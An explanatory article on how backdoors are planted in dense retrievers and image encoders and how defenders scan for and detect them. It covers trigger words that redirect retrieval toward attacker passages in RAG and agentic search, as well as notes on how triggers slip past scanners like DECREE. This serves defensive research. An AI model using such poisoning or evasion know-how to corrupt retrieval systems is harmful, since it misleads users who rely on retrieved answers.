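# Scanning and repairing embedding models and retrievers for implanted backdoors

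## What a backdoored retriever does, and what a defender can inspect

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input such as a sentence or an image into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. A dense retriever compares the vector of a query with the vectors of stored documents and returns the closest documents. Many search systems use dense retrievers, and so does much retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model reads the retrieved passages before it answers. Training a good retriever is expensive, so many developers download a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) from a public hub such as Hugging Face.

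A backdoor is a hidden association that someone has put into those weights. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input (a word, a phrase, a style of writing, a pattern in an image), and then its output changes in a way the attacker chose. In an image classifier, the change is a wrong label. For retrievers, which don't assign labels, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) locates the damage in the geometry of the vector space. The model maps a triggered input to the wrong position, which changes the list of nearest documents.

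### Scores, rankings and the contrastive loss

The widely copied design from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) has two encoders, one for queries and one for documents. Call them $f$ and $g$. The score of document $d$ for query $x$ is $s(x,d)=\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(d))$, where sim is either the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

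Cosine similarity ignores the length of two vectors and ranges from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way. The retriever sorts the documents by score and returns the K highest-scoring ones, called the top-K. Some retrievers use a single network to embed both queries and documents.

Encoding queries and documents separately lets an operator compute every document vector in advance, store the vectors in an index, and encode only the query at search time (*RocketQA*, 2020). The stored vectors depend on the document encoder's weights, so anyone who repairs that encoder has to encode the whole corpus again.

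Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced and which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) writes in the common form with cosine similarity and a temperature:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(x,d_0)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{N}\exp(s(x,d_i)/\tau)}$$

Here $d_0$ is the document that matches the query, $d_1,\dots,d_N$ are documents that do not, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in score matter. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the matching document among all $N+1$ documents, so the loss is small when the match scores much higher than the rest. Most of the non-matching documents don't have to be collected separately. In a batch of $B$ questions, each with its own passage, the other questions' passages serve as the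 non-matching documents, which gives $B^2$ pairs to learn from.

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors of length 1 shows how a trigger affects retrieval. The query is "When did the town rebuild the bridge?", and the trigger is the word "kindly" placed before it.

| Document | Vector | Score, clean query (1, 0) | Score, triggered query (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: history of the bridge | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.54 |
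| B: the river it crosses | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: advertisement for shoes | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The extra word would hardly move the query in a clean model, but in this one it moves the query towards C, so the ranking changes from A, B, C to C, B, A even though the documents are the same. If the retriever returns two results, the downstream language model receives the passages about the river and the shoes, but not A, the only passage with the answer.

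The loss does not protect against this because it doesn't test whether a pair makes sense. With $\tau=0.1$ and A as the match, the clean query has a loss of 0.18. If C is labeled as the match instead, the same vectors give a loss of 9.78, and training would move the vectors to reduce it.

### What the trigger does to the results

Backdoors in retrievers differ in where the trigger appears and how it changes the ranking. In the simplest kind, a trigger in the query moves the query's embedding closer to those of one document or a small set of documents. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used both odd tokens such as "cf" and ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which a user could type without knowing the backdoor existed. The triggered queries retrieved passages that the attacker had added to the document collection.

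An attacker need not add any documents to the collection being searched. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied agentic search, in which a language model issues a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. One of their backdoored retrievers returned an existing page about Pavia Cathedral when a question contained the word "author". The page ranked in the top three in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of these questions, even though the agent kept changing its queries. On clean questions, it appeared in fewer than 3% of searches.

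In other cases the mark is in the document, and it lifts that document for queries on a certain subject. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied a retriever that finds example code for a programming assistant. When a request contained the word "file", the retriever favoured snippets in which a particular rare name appeared. With ten insecure snippets carrying that name in the collection, at least one reached the top five for 50% of such requests when the attacker knew the collection's contents, and for 39% when the attacker did not. The older BadCode attack, from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), managed about 2% in the first of those settings. (Work on code search tends to call the query word the "target" and the mark in the code the "trigger", which can confuse anyone comparing it with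 the rest of the literature.)

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes BaD-DPR, a backdoored retriever whose trigger is grammatical errors in both the query and the planted passages. When a query contains such errors, the retriever favours planted passages that also contain them. It responds to 27 kinds of error, which makes the backdoor harder to find with a scanner that searches for a single trigger word.

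Some backdoors push supporting evidence out of the results without promoting any particular passage. The untargeted backdoor that Xu and colleagues built replaces useful passages with barely relevant ones, which vary each time. They measured the harm by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. Inserting the trigger cut F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. A variant made the retriever return passages that kept the agent searching. At its strongest, it lengthened searches by 78% to 88%, and the answers also got worse.

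### Why good scores on clean queries settle little

All these retrievers score about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever found the right passage in the top five for 67.4% of clean queries from the Natural Questions dataset, against 68.5% for a clean model; on another dataset, SQuAD, the backdoored model did slightly better. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests, F1 on clean questions changed by at most 1.92 points and sometimes rose. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of under 1% between its altered retriever and the original on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests.

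A backdoor can leave a benchmark average almost unchanged if its trigger is rare. Xu and colleagues found that "author" occurs naturally as a separate word in 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, two question-answering datasets. If a backdoor lowered the score by 30 points on each of those questions and had no effect elsewhere, the overall average would fall by 0.24 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on MuSiQue, too little to notice. A nonsense token such as "cf" might never occur in the benchmark.

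The backdoor can still harm ordinary users. On 90 unaltered questions containing "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. A defender who grouped the test questions by that word would have seen the drop, but there are many words to try, and the trigger may instead be a phrase or a writing style.

Testing on clean queries does catch crude backdoors, so a low score is a reason to reject a checkpoint. Code retrieval is commonly scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result. Three queries with first correct results in positions 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. In tests by Li and colleagues, the clean retriever had an MRR of 0.614 and one BadCode retriever dropped to 0.543. Their own backdoored retrievers scored between 0.657 and 0.669 on queries without the target word, better than the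 clean one. They suggest the backdoor sharpened the boundary between target queries and others, but most of the rival attacks they tested show a similar rise, so the cause may be the training or the choice of queries. Whatever the cause, a good score is weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

### What the defender holds

The defender has downloaded a retriever and must decide whether to use it. Many such models are available, most of them unvetted. Dai and colleagues count more than 355 fine-tuned versions of a single encoder, bge-m3, and 67 quantized ones (compressed to run on smaller machines). One Korean adaptation has been downloaded over 85,000 times. The safetensors file format used on model hubs blocks malicious code from running when a model loads, but it doesn't protect against malicious weights.

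Having the weights is a strong position in some respects. The defender can encode any input, compute gradients and alter the model. The training data are usually missing, and a malicious publisher has no reason to release the real set. What else the defender has varies:

| Material | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint's weights | Inspecting embeddings, searching for a trigger by optimisation, changing the model |
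| Clean queries, perhaps with their matching documents | Measuring ordinary quality, fitting a detector, fine-tuning |
| The corpus | Examining real ranked lists and the answers built on them |
| A trusted reference, meaning a checkpoint believed clean | Comparing how two models treat the same input |

Methods for finding backdoors assume different rows of that table, so their results are hard to compare without checking which rows each method assumes. Among the detectors that Xu and colleagues tested, some need only the query embeddings, and one needs only the identities of the returned documents. Their versions of trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that sets off a backdoor, also need gradients and a clean reference retriever. The clean reference is a demanding requirement. A defender with a clean model that did the same job equally well would just deploy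 it, so in practice the reference will tend to be a related but different model, such as the base model that the suspect model is said to derive from.

The amount of clean data a defender has also matters. For repair, Xu and colleagues gave their simulated defender 27,500 clean query-document pairs. A large company might have that many for its own subject, but a small team adapting a legal search tool in a less common language may well not.

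### Model, input or data

The term "backdoor detection" covers three different problems. The first is deciding whether a model checkpoint is backdoored. A defender does this before deployment and needs a single verdict. The second is deciding whether a query that arrives while the system is running contains a trigger. The third is deciding whether someone has poisoned a particular document or training example.

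Success at one of these can be mistaken for success at another. Xu and colleagues state that their detection tests measure separation between inputs and do not determine whether the model is backdoored. Suppose a detector gives high scores to questions containing "author" and low scores to everything else. That looks impressive on a backdoored model, but the word might also produce unusual embeddings in a clean model, and only a run on clean models would reveal this. Showing that a method can identify backdoored checkpoints requires testing it on both clean and backdoored checkpoints, with a threshold fixed in advance.

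Checking the data also has limits. Li and colleagues ran their detectors on code snippets, so their results concern which snippets to remove and don't show whether the retriever can be trusted. Inspecting documents cannot help when the attacker leaves the corpus alone, as in the Pavia Cathedral case, because every document is genuine. A defender without the training set also cannot check it for poisoned examples.

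### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works as the attacker intended. For attacks that plant documents, researchers usually report ASR@k, the share of triggered queries with at least one planted document in the top k results. Suppose that, of 200 triggered queries, 20 have a planted document in first place, 90 have one in the top five and 120 have one in the top ten. Then ASR@1 is 10%, ASR@5 is 45% and ASR@10 is 60%. ASR@k never falls as k grows, so two attacks are comparable only at the same k. The most relevant k is the number of passages the language model will read.

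An ASR also needs baselines from a clean model and from clean queries, since a planted document can turn up by chance or because it is relevant. In Long and colleagues' results on SQuAD at k = 5, the clean model returned a planted passage for 0.20% of clean queries. The backdoored model did so for 1.46% of clean queries and 52.22% of queries with grammatical errors. The last figure was 74.02% at k = 50. Untargeted backdoors have no planted document to count, so the natural measure is the loss of answer quality or of correct documents.

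The common measure for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two triggered queries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the triggered query scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 50%.

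A value far below 50% is also informative, because reversing the scores turns 10% into 90%. Xu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 50%, which treats 10% and 90% alike. This is a fair test of whether any signal exists, but in practice a defender who does not know the trigger may not know whether to reverse the scores.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare triggers are. In TriviaQA, 8 in every 1,000 questions contain the trigger. A detector that catches 7 of those 8 and wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions would raise about 57 alarms, about 50 of them false.

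## Why scanners built for classifiers have no label to test

Most tools for judging a whole checkpoint come from work on classifiers and depend on the list of classes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* that most detectors for a finished classifier compute one number per class and report a backdoor when one class is a clear outlier. An embedding model has no classes, so a defender needs a substitute for them to use such a detector.

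### One search per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical scanner. Suppose a sticker makes an image classifier label any picture "speed limit". A change no bigger than the sticker is then enough to move every picture into that class. Moving every picture into another class should take a larger change, because it has to outweigh what the pictures actually show. So for each class, the scanner finds the smallest change that moves clean images from all the other classes into that class, then compares the sizes of these changes.

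A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, it gives

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a candidate target class $y_t$ and a classifier $h$, the scanner solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell(y_t,h(x'))+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

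over a set of clean images. Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives $y_t$ a high probability. The second term adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the trigger covers. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger kept working on more than 99% of the images.

This yields one trigger size $s_i$ per class. The anomaly index of a class is

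$$A_i=\frac{|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The constant 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

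Here are ten invented trigger sizes, in pixels, for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 83 | 140 | 74 | 88 | 30 | 79 | 92 | 101 | 62 | 70 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 59 | 7 | 7 | 51 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

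The median size is 81 and the median distance from it is 11, so the denominator is 16.3. Class 4 gets an index of 51/16.3, or 3.1, and the scanner reports it as the target of a backdoor. Class 1 has a higher index, but its trigger is unusually large, which does not indicate a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues ran this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The backdoored models all had an index above 3, and the clean ones were all below 2. The method works less well on large triggers. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, tested it on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. The search can also settle on a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. With a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane", it recovered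 something like the rectangle in 60% of runs and something like a wing in the rest.

The scanner ABS raises the activation of each neuron in turn, looking for one that increases a particular class's score whatever the input is. It reconstructs a trigger from that neuron, then measures the share of images on which the trigger works. ABS needs only one image per class, and in most settings it detected over 90% of the backdoored models. However, it assumes that a single neuron can set off the backdoor, and it still needs class scores.

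### What goes missing when the output is a vector

The mask and pattern would work just as well on an image encoder, but the target is a problem. A classifier has a finite list of possible targets, whereas a backdoored embedding model can send triggered inputs to any point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

An embedding model outputs no class probabilities, so a scanner cannot use cross-entropy to search for a trigger. A defender could instead minimise the distance to a point in the embedding space, but would have to choose the point and decide how close counts as success. In a classifier, the search succeeds when the input crosses the boundary into the target class.

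Even a defender who guessed the right point would have no other classes to compare it with. In the table above, 30 pixels is suspicious only because the other classes needed so many more. The outlier test fails even with two classes, because the median then lies halfway between the two sizes. Both sizes are equally far from it, so each has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however different they are. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore marked Neural Cleanse as not applicable to their two-class tasks in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*.

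They also tried the test on backdoors that shift every class to the next one, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. Its AUROC was 51% on handwritten digits and 52% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. Triggered inputs in such a model don't all go to one class, so no class has an unusually small trigger. An untargeted backdoor in a retriever is much like this, and adding labels alone would not let the test detect it.

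A single coordinate of the vector has no fixed meaning, so it can't stand in for a class score when running ABS. Rotating all the query and document vectors together can change every coordinate while leaving every similarity score the same.

### Scanning a classifier built on top of the encoder

The obvious workaround is to train a small classifier on the encoder's vectors and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, which introduced the DECREE scanner. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a backdoor that sent triggered images to the embedding of a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a set of house numbers. They trained separate classifiers for SVHN, STL-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), then ran both scanners on each. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) ran the same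 test on two attacks that poison unlabelled training images, with "airplane" as the target. SSL-Backdoor's trigger is a small patch, and CTRL's is a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

| Source and attack | Downstream task | Neural Cleanse index (flags above 2) | ABS score (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
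| Zheng and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Zheng and colleagues, CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the defender has to know the attacker's target and the task it belongs to. Their results are consistent with this, since both scanners flagged a backdoor on SVHN, which contains the target, and neither did on the other two tasks. But the results for the other attacks suggest that even this knowledge may not be enough. STL-10 has an airplane class, yet both scanners missed both attacks there, and they missed CTRL on CIFAR-10 itself. The results also cover only one backdoored encoder per attack and no clean encoders, so it's hard to know how meaningful an index of 2.05 or 2.18 is against a threshold of 2.

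It isn't obvious why the scan fails when the target class is absent. A traffic-sign classifier has to assign some sign to the embedding of a house number, so the trigger could still send every image to that one class. Perhaps the target embedding falls near a boundary, or in a class that is easy to reach anyway, so the size of its trigger no longer stands out. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, also found that defences applied to the finished downstream classifier often fail. In their contrastively trained models, the embeddings of triggered images overlapped with those of ordinary images from the target class, while in models trained with labels the two formed separate clusters. A trigger is harder for a scanner to detect when it resembles a natural feature of the class.

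The main obstacles to this workaround are that a defender needs labelled data for every task they try and has no way to know when they have tried enough tasks. Computing time is a smaller problem. Feng and colleagues needed between 15 and 60 minutes to train each classifier and at most 16 minutes for a scan.

### Treating every document as a label

Similarity search doesn't even use a downstream classifier. Feng and colleagues make this point about zero-shot classification, in which a model compares an image with a list of captions and picks the nearest. A dense retriever does the same with a query and a corpus, so it has no trained layer on top for a scanner to examine.

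In principle, a fixed list of captions or documents can serve as the classes. The InfoNCE loss is a cross-entropy over documents, so a defender could pick one document as the target, search for the smallest change that makes every query retrieve it, and repeat the search for every document in the corpus.

Scanning time grows with the size of the corpus. On a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for the whole model. At that speed per document, scanning 100,000 documents would take 17 days, and 10 million would take more than four and a half years. Stopping most searches early cut their time on the face model by 75%, and a defender could also divide the work among many processors. These figures come from a small image model on a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card, so they are only a rough guide for a text retriever.

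False alarms would also increase. In the backdoored face model, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets. At the same rate, a scan of 100,000 documents would wrongly flag about 1,800, each of which would need a closer look.

The target document may also be missing from the list. TrojanRAG's triggered queries retrieve passages that the attacker adds, possibly after the scan. An untargeted backdoor has no single target document, so a scan for one could examine the entire corpus and find nothing.

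### Training a detector on thousands of other models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), from the 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues, does not search for a target label. The defender trains many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect, half of them clean and half with backdoors whose triggers, sizes and targets vary at random. The defender then gives every shadow model the same ten inputs and trains a second network, the meta-classifier, to recognize from the outputs which models have backdoors. This training also adjusts the ten inputs to make the outputs as informative as possible.

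MNTD averaged an AUROC of 97% across tasks in images, speech, text and electricity records. On backdoors that shift every class to the next, it scored at least 98.6%, although no shadow model had a backdoor of that kind. So it doesn't depend on one class standing out. But it takes class scores as input, so a version for encoders would have to use vectors or the similarities between them.

MNTD's setup time depends on how quickly the defender can train the shadow models. For handwritten digits, each model took about 12 seconds to train, so 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models took about 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds. Feng and colleagues put the time to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive training at 48 hours. At that rate, 2,048 backdoored encoders would take 98,304 hours, or about 11 years, on a single machine. MNTD also gave good results with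 128 models of each kind, but 128 backdoored encoders would still take 256 days.

This may be too pessimistic for retrievers. In their study of agentic search, Xu and colleagues implanted each untargeted backdoor by fine-tuning an existing retriever for two passes over about 30,000 examples. A defender with a clean base model could make shadow retrievers the same way, which should take far less compute than training encoders from scratch. It would be harder to choose shadow backdoors varied enough to train the meta-classifier to detect one that nobody has described.

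### What can stand in for a label

SSL-Cleanse, the closest adaptation of Neural Cleanse, replaces the classes with clusters. It groups the embeddings of unlabelled images, finds for each cluster the smallest trigger that moves images from the other clusters into it, and applies Neural Cleanse's anomaly index with the same threshold of 2. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, and it classified 81% of them correctly. It missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged about one in eight of the clean ones.

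The scanner has to estimate the number of clusters, and a poor estimate lowers detection accuracy. On a set of images with 100 categories, a standard method gave an estimate of 20 clusters. Averaging the clustering scores for neighbouring numbers of clusters raised the estimate to 100, and detection accuracy rose by 30%, to 80%. Search queries may not fall into a clear number of groups, so the number of clusters could be harder to estimate for a text retriever than for a benchmark of labelled photographs.

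Other methods don't use classes. DECREE searches for a small trigger that makes the embeddings of unrelated images similar, regardless of where in the embedding space they cluster. This removes the need to guess the target, but it assumes that triggered inputs map to the same region.

A trusted clean model can also substitute for the missing labels. The defender looks for an input change that moves the suspect model's embeddings far but the clean model's only a little, as Xu and colleagues did when they adapted Neural Cleanse to retrieval. The clean model shows how large an ordinary response to that change would be, a baseline that the other classes provide when scanning a classifier.

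The defender can also measure how much adding a word to the query changes the retrieved documents. Li and colleagues solved a similar problem in language models by measuring the harm directly. Their backdoor lengthens answers and so has no target class, and their detector scores a candidate trigger by how much it changes the average response length. In retrieval, some change is normal, since adding "not" or "author" to a question should alter the results, so the defender needs a baseline for ordinary words. The measurement also requires a corpus.

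An untargeted backdoor has no common destination for triggered queries. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to promote, for each triggered query, a passage that the original retriever had ranked near the bottom for that query. Training therefore pushes different queries toward different passages, though some clustering could still arise by accident if the same odd passages rank last for many queries. The defender can still compare the model with a trusted reference and measure how the retrieved documents change when a word is added. Without a clean model, the defender can only measure the change and must judge how much a harmless word should alter the results.

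## Recovering a trigger from an image encoder without labels

DECREE is based on a measurement by Feng and colleagues. They ran 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images through a clean encoder and a backdoored one, with and without the backdoor's trigger stamped on, and took the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings.

| | Plain images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
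| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The clean and backdoored encoders give similar results on images without the trigger. Adding the trigger makes the vectors of different images slightly more similar even on the clean encoder, presumably because the images then have something in common. On the backdoored encoder, the trigger overrides the rest of the image, so a truck and a frog get nearly the same vector.

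A defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't fill in the right-hand column, but can search for the smallest change that produces a similarity of 0.99. A backdoored encoder has a dense region close to the embeddings of ordinary images that a small patch can reach. A clean encoder has no such region, so the search has to overwrite much more of each image.

### What the search minimises

DECREE stamps a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ onto each image $x$ in the same way as Neural Cleanse, but it only requires the stamped images $x'$ to resemble each other. For a batch of $N$ images and an encoder $f$, their mean similarity is

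$$S(m,\Delta)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)$$

and the scanner solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(m,\Delta)>0.99$$

(Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, with 1 for a pixel that stays, but still print the objective as minimising $m$. Taken literally, that would reward covering the whole image, so the quantity they mean must be $1-m$, which is the $m$ used here.)

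The final mask $\tilde m$ gives the encoder's score:

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde m\rVert_1}{\lVert\hat x\rVert_1}$$

where $\hat x$ is the input with the largest possible $L^1$ norm. Dividing by that norm lets one threshold serve encoders that take images of different sizes. DECREE reports a backdoor if the score is below 0.1.

This fixed threshold of 0.1 replaces the comparison between classes in Neural Cleanse. Feng and colleagues justify it by the size of plausible triggers. They tested square triggers covering 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, and all of them scored below 0.05, because the encoder learns only part of the trigger. They argue that larger triggers would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use. This explains why backdoored encoders should fall below the threshold, but only tests on clean encoders can show whether those stay above it.

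### One scan from start to finish

Suppose the suspect encoder is a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. A white 10-by-10-pixel square in the lower-right corner of an image triggers its backdoor. The defender has 1,000 unlabelled images and starts from a random mask and pattern.

In each round the scanner stamps the current candidate onto a batch of 128 images, encodes them and averages the 16,384 cosine values. The optimiser first adjusts the mask and pattern to raise this mean. Once the mean passes 0.99, the optimiser can shrink the mask while the mean stays above that level.

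Over five encoders with this backdoor, the final size averaged 113.99. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a maximum norm of 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072, so the score is 113.99/3,072, or 0.037, and DECREE flags the encoder. The recovered pattern tends to collect near the same corner as the white square but is not a copy of it. On a clean encoder, the pattern spreads over the whole image.

A scan takes 15 to 20 seconds because it runs one search per encoder rather than one per class. It also needs little data. With 50 images instead of 1,000, the score was 0.034. The colour of the trigger matters more. A green square scored 0.082 and a purple one 0.081, both below the threshold but much closer to it than the white square's score.

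### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues scanned 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. Some were versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and captions in the same space, so it can search for images by text. An attacker who backdoors CLIP can choose captions as the target instead of an image.

| Training data | Backdoor's target | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders flagged |
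|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 2 of 75 | 225 of 225 |
| ImageNet | Image | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP's image-caption pairs | Image | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP's image-caption pairs | Captions | 0 of 12 | 33 of 36 |

That makes 439 correct verdicts out of 444, or 98.9%, and the AUROC was 99.8%.

All three misses came from backdoors that map triggered images to captions containing the word "one". DECREE caught 9 of those 12 encoders and cleared all 12 clean ones, an accuracy of 87.5%. Feng and colleagues explain that a caption target is several targets, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of a one", so triggered images cluster less tightly. But DECREE caught every encoder targeting "priority" or "truck", which used the same caption templates, so something about "one" must also have contributed to the misses. A slightly higher threshold would have separated these encoders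 too, but a defender would have to know to raise it.

The defender doesn't need the encoder's own training data. Feng and colleagues used STL-10 photographs to search for triggers in encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the search still clearly distinguished the backdoored encoders from the clean ones. The CLIP results in the table also come from substitute images, because CLIP's training set is not public.

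These are good results, but the test set favoured the scanner. For image targets, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered images. Their standard trigger was a fixed patch that works on any picture.

### Triggers that the search misses

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE on three attacks that poison the training data. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a score of about 0.08, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23.

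SSL-Backdoor also uses a patch, but its success rate in this test was under 10%. If the trigger shifts the embeddings of only a few images, stamping it on a batch won't bring the embeddings together. The same attack can be strong enough to worry a defender. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) raised its success rate to 82% by poisoning 5% of the training data. Neither group ran DECREE on that stronger version.

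CTRL's faint pattern covers the whole image, but the penalty on the mask's total size steers DECREE towards small patches.

Input-specific triggers are even harder to recover, because no single mask and pattern can represent a change that differs from image to image. Feng and colleagues tried to implant two such triggers, WaNet (which slightly warps the image) and Invisible (which hides a message in it). Each attack succeeded on about 10% of images in a ten-class task, no better than chance. Feng and colleagues concluded that such attacks hardly work on encoders trained without labels.

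GhostEncoder backdoors an image encoder with invisible triggers that differ from image to image. It uses a neural network to hide the same message in every image, which adds different noise to each one. It then fine-tunes the encoder to give those images embeddings close to that of a reference image. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered images. It was much less reliable on other datasets. On images of house numbers, the success rate was 24.4%, compared with 21.0% for the same triggered images on a clean encoder.

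Wang, Yin and colleagues argue that DECREE could not detect GhostEncoder, but they report no scan. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive. GhostEncoder's training pulls triggered images towards one place, so the dense region should exist, and DECREE would succeed if any small patch led there, even one quite unlike the real trigger. *IPBA* (2025) does report scores for a related attack, which plants imperceptible triggers in encoders that several parties train together without pooling their data. All its triggers scored above 0.1.

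DECREE may also miss an untargeted backdoor. An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to evade its similarity test, though this lowers the attack's success rate.

### Searching beyond patches

UNICORN, from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, widens the search to other kinds of trigger. It assumes that a complicated trigger becomes a simple mask and pattern once the image is in the right representation:

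$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x)+m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts an image from pixels into that representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's formula for a patch. Other choices of $\phi$ cover colour filters, warping and changes in colour depth. The defender doesn't know which one the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for $m$ and $\Delta$.

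That freedom could produce transformations that fool any model, backdoored or not, so UNICORN adds several constraints. Transforming an image and then reversing the transformation must nearly reproduce it, the mask must be small, and the stamped image must look much like the original. The recovered trigger must also act through a small part of the network. By default, UNICORN keeps about a tenth of the stamped image's activations in an intermediate layer and takes the rest from a different picture, and the model should still output the target label.

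Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN on classifiers with eight kinds of backdoor. The recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average. This figure measures how well UNICORN reconstructs triggers, not how often it distinguishes clean models from backdoored ones.

UNICORN runs one search per label, but an encoder has no labels. A defender could instead choose a reference image for each suspected target and search for a trigger that pulls stamped images towards that image's embedding. This would require guessing the target, which DECREE avoids. Using DECREE's similarity condition might remove the need to guess, but a flexible $\phi$ can make any two images similar by removing their content. The 0.1 threshold would then mean little, and defenders would have to find a new one by testing clean encoders.

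### Checking images as they arrive

Other detectors look for signs of a trigger in each incoming image instead of trying to recover the trigger. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its embedding and a few visible patches. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an airplane, the decoder will draw something closer to an airplane, and the result will differ sharply from the input. DeDe flags an image when the squared error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training. The decoder needs the visible patches because an embedding alone holds too little detail. They make up 10% of the image in training but only about 1% in testing, so the result depends mostly on the embedding.

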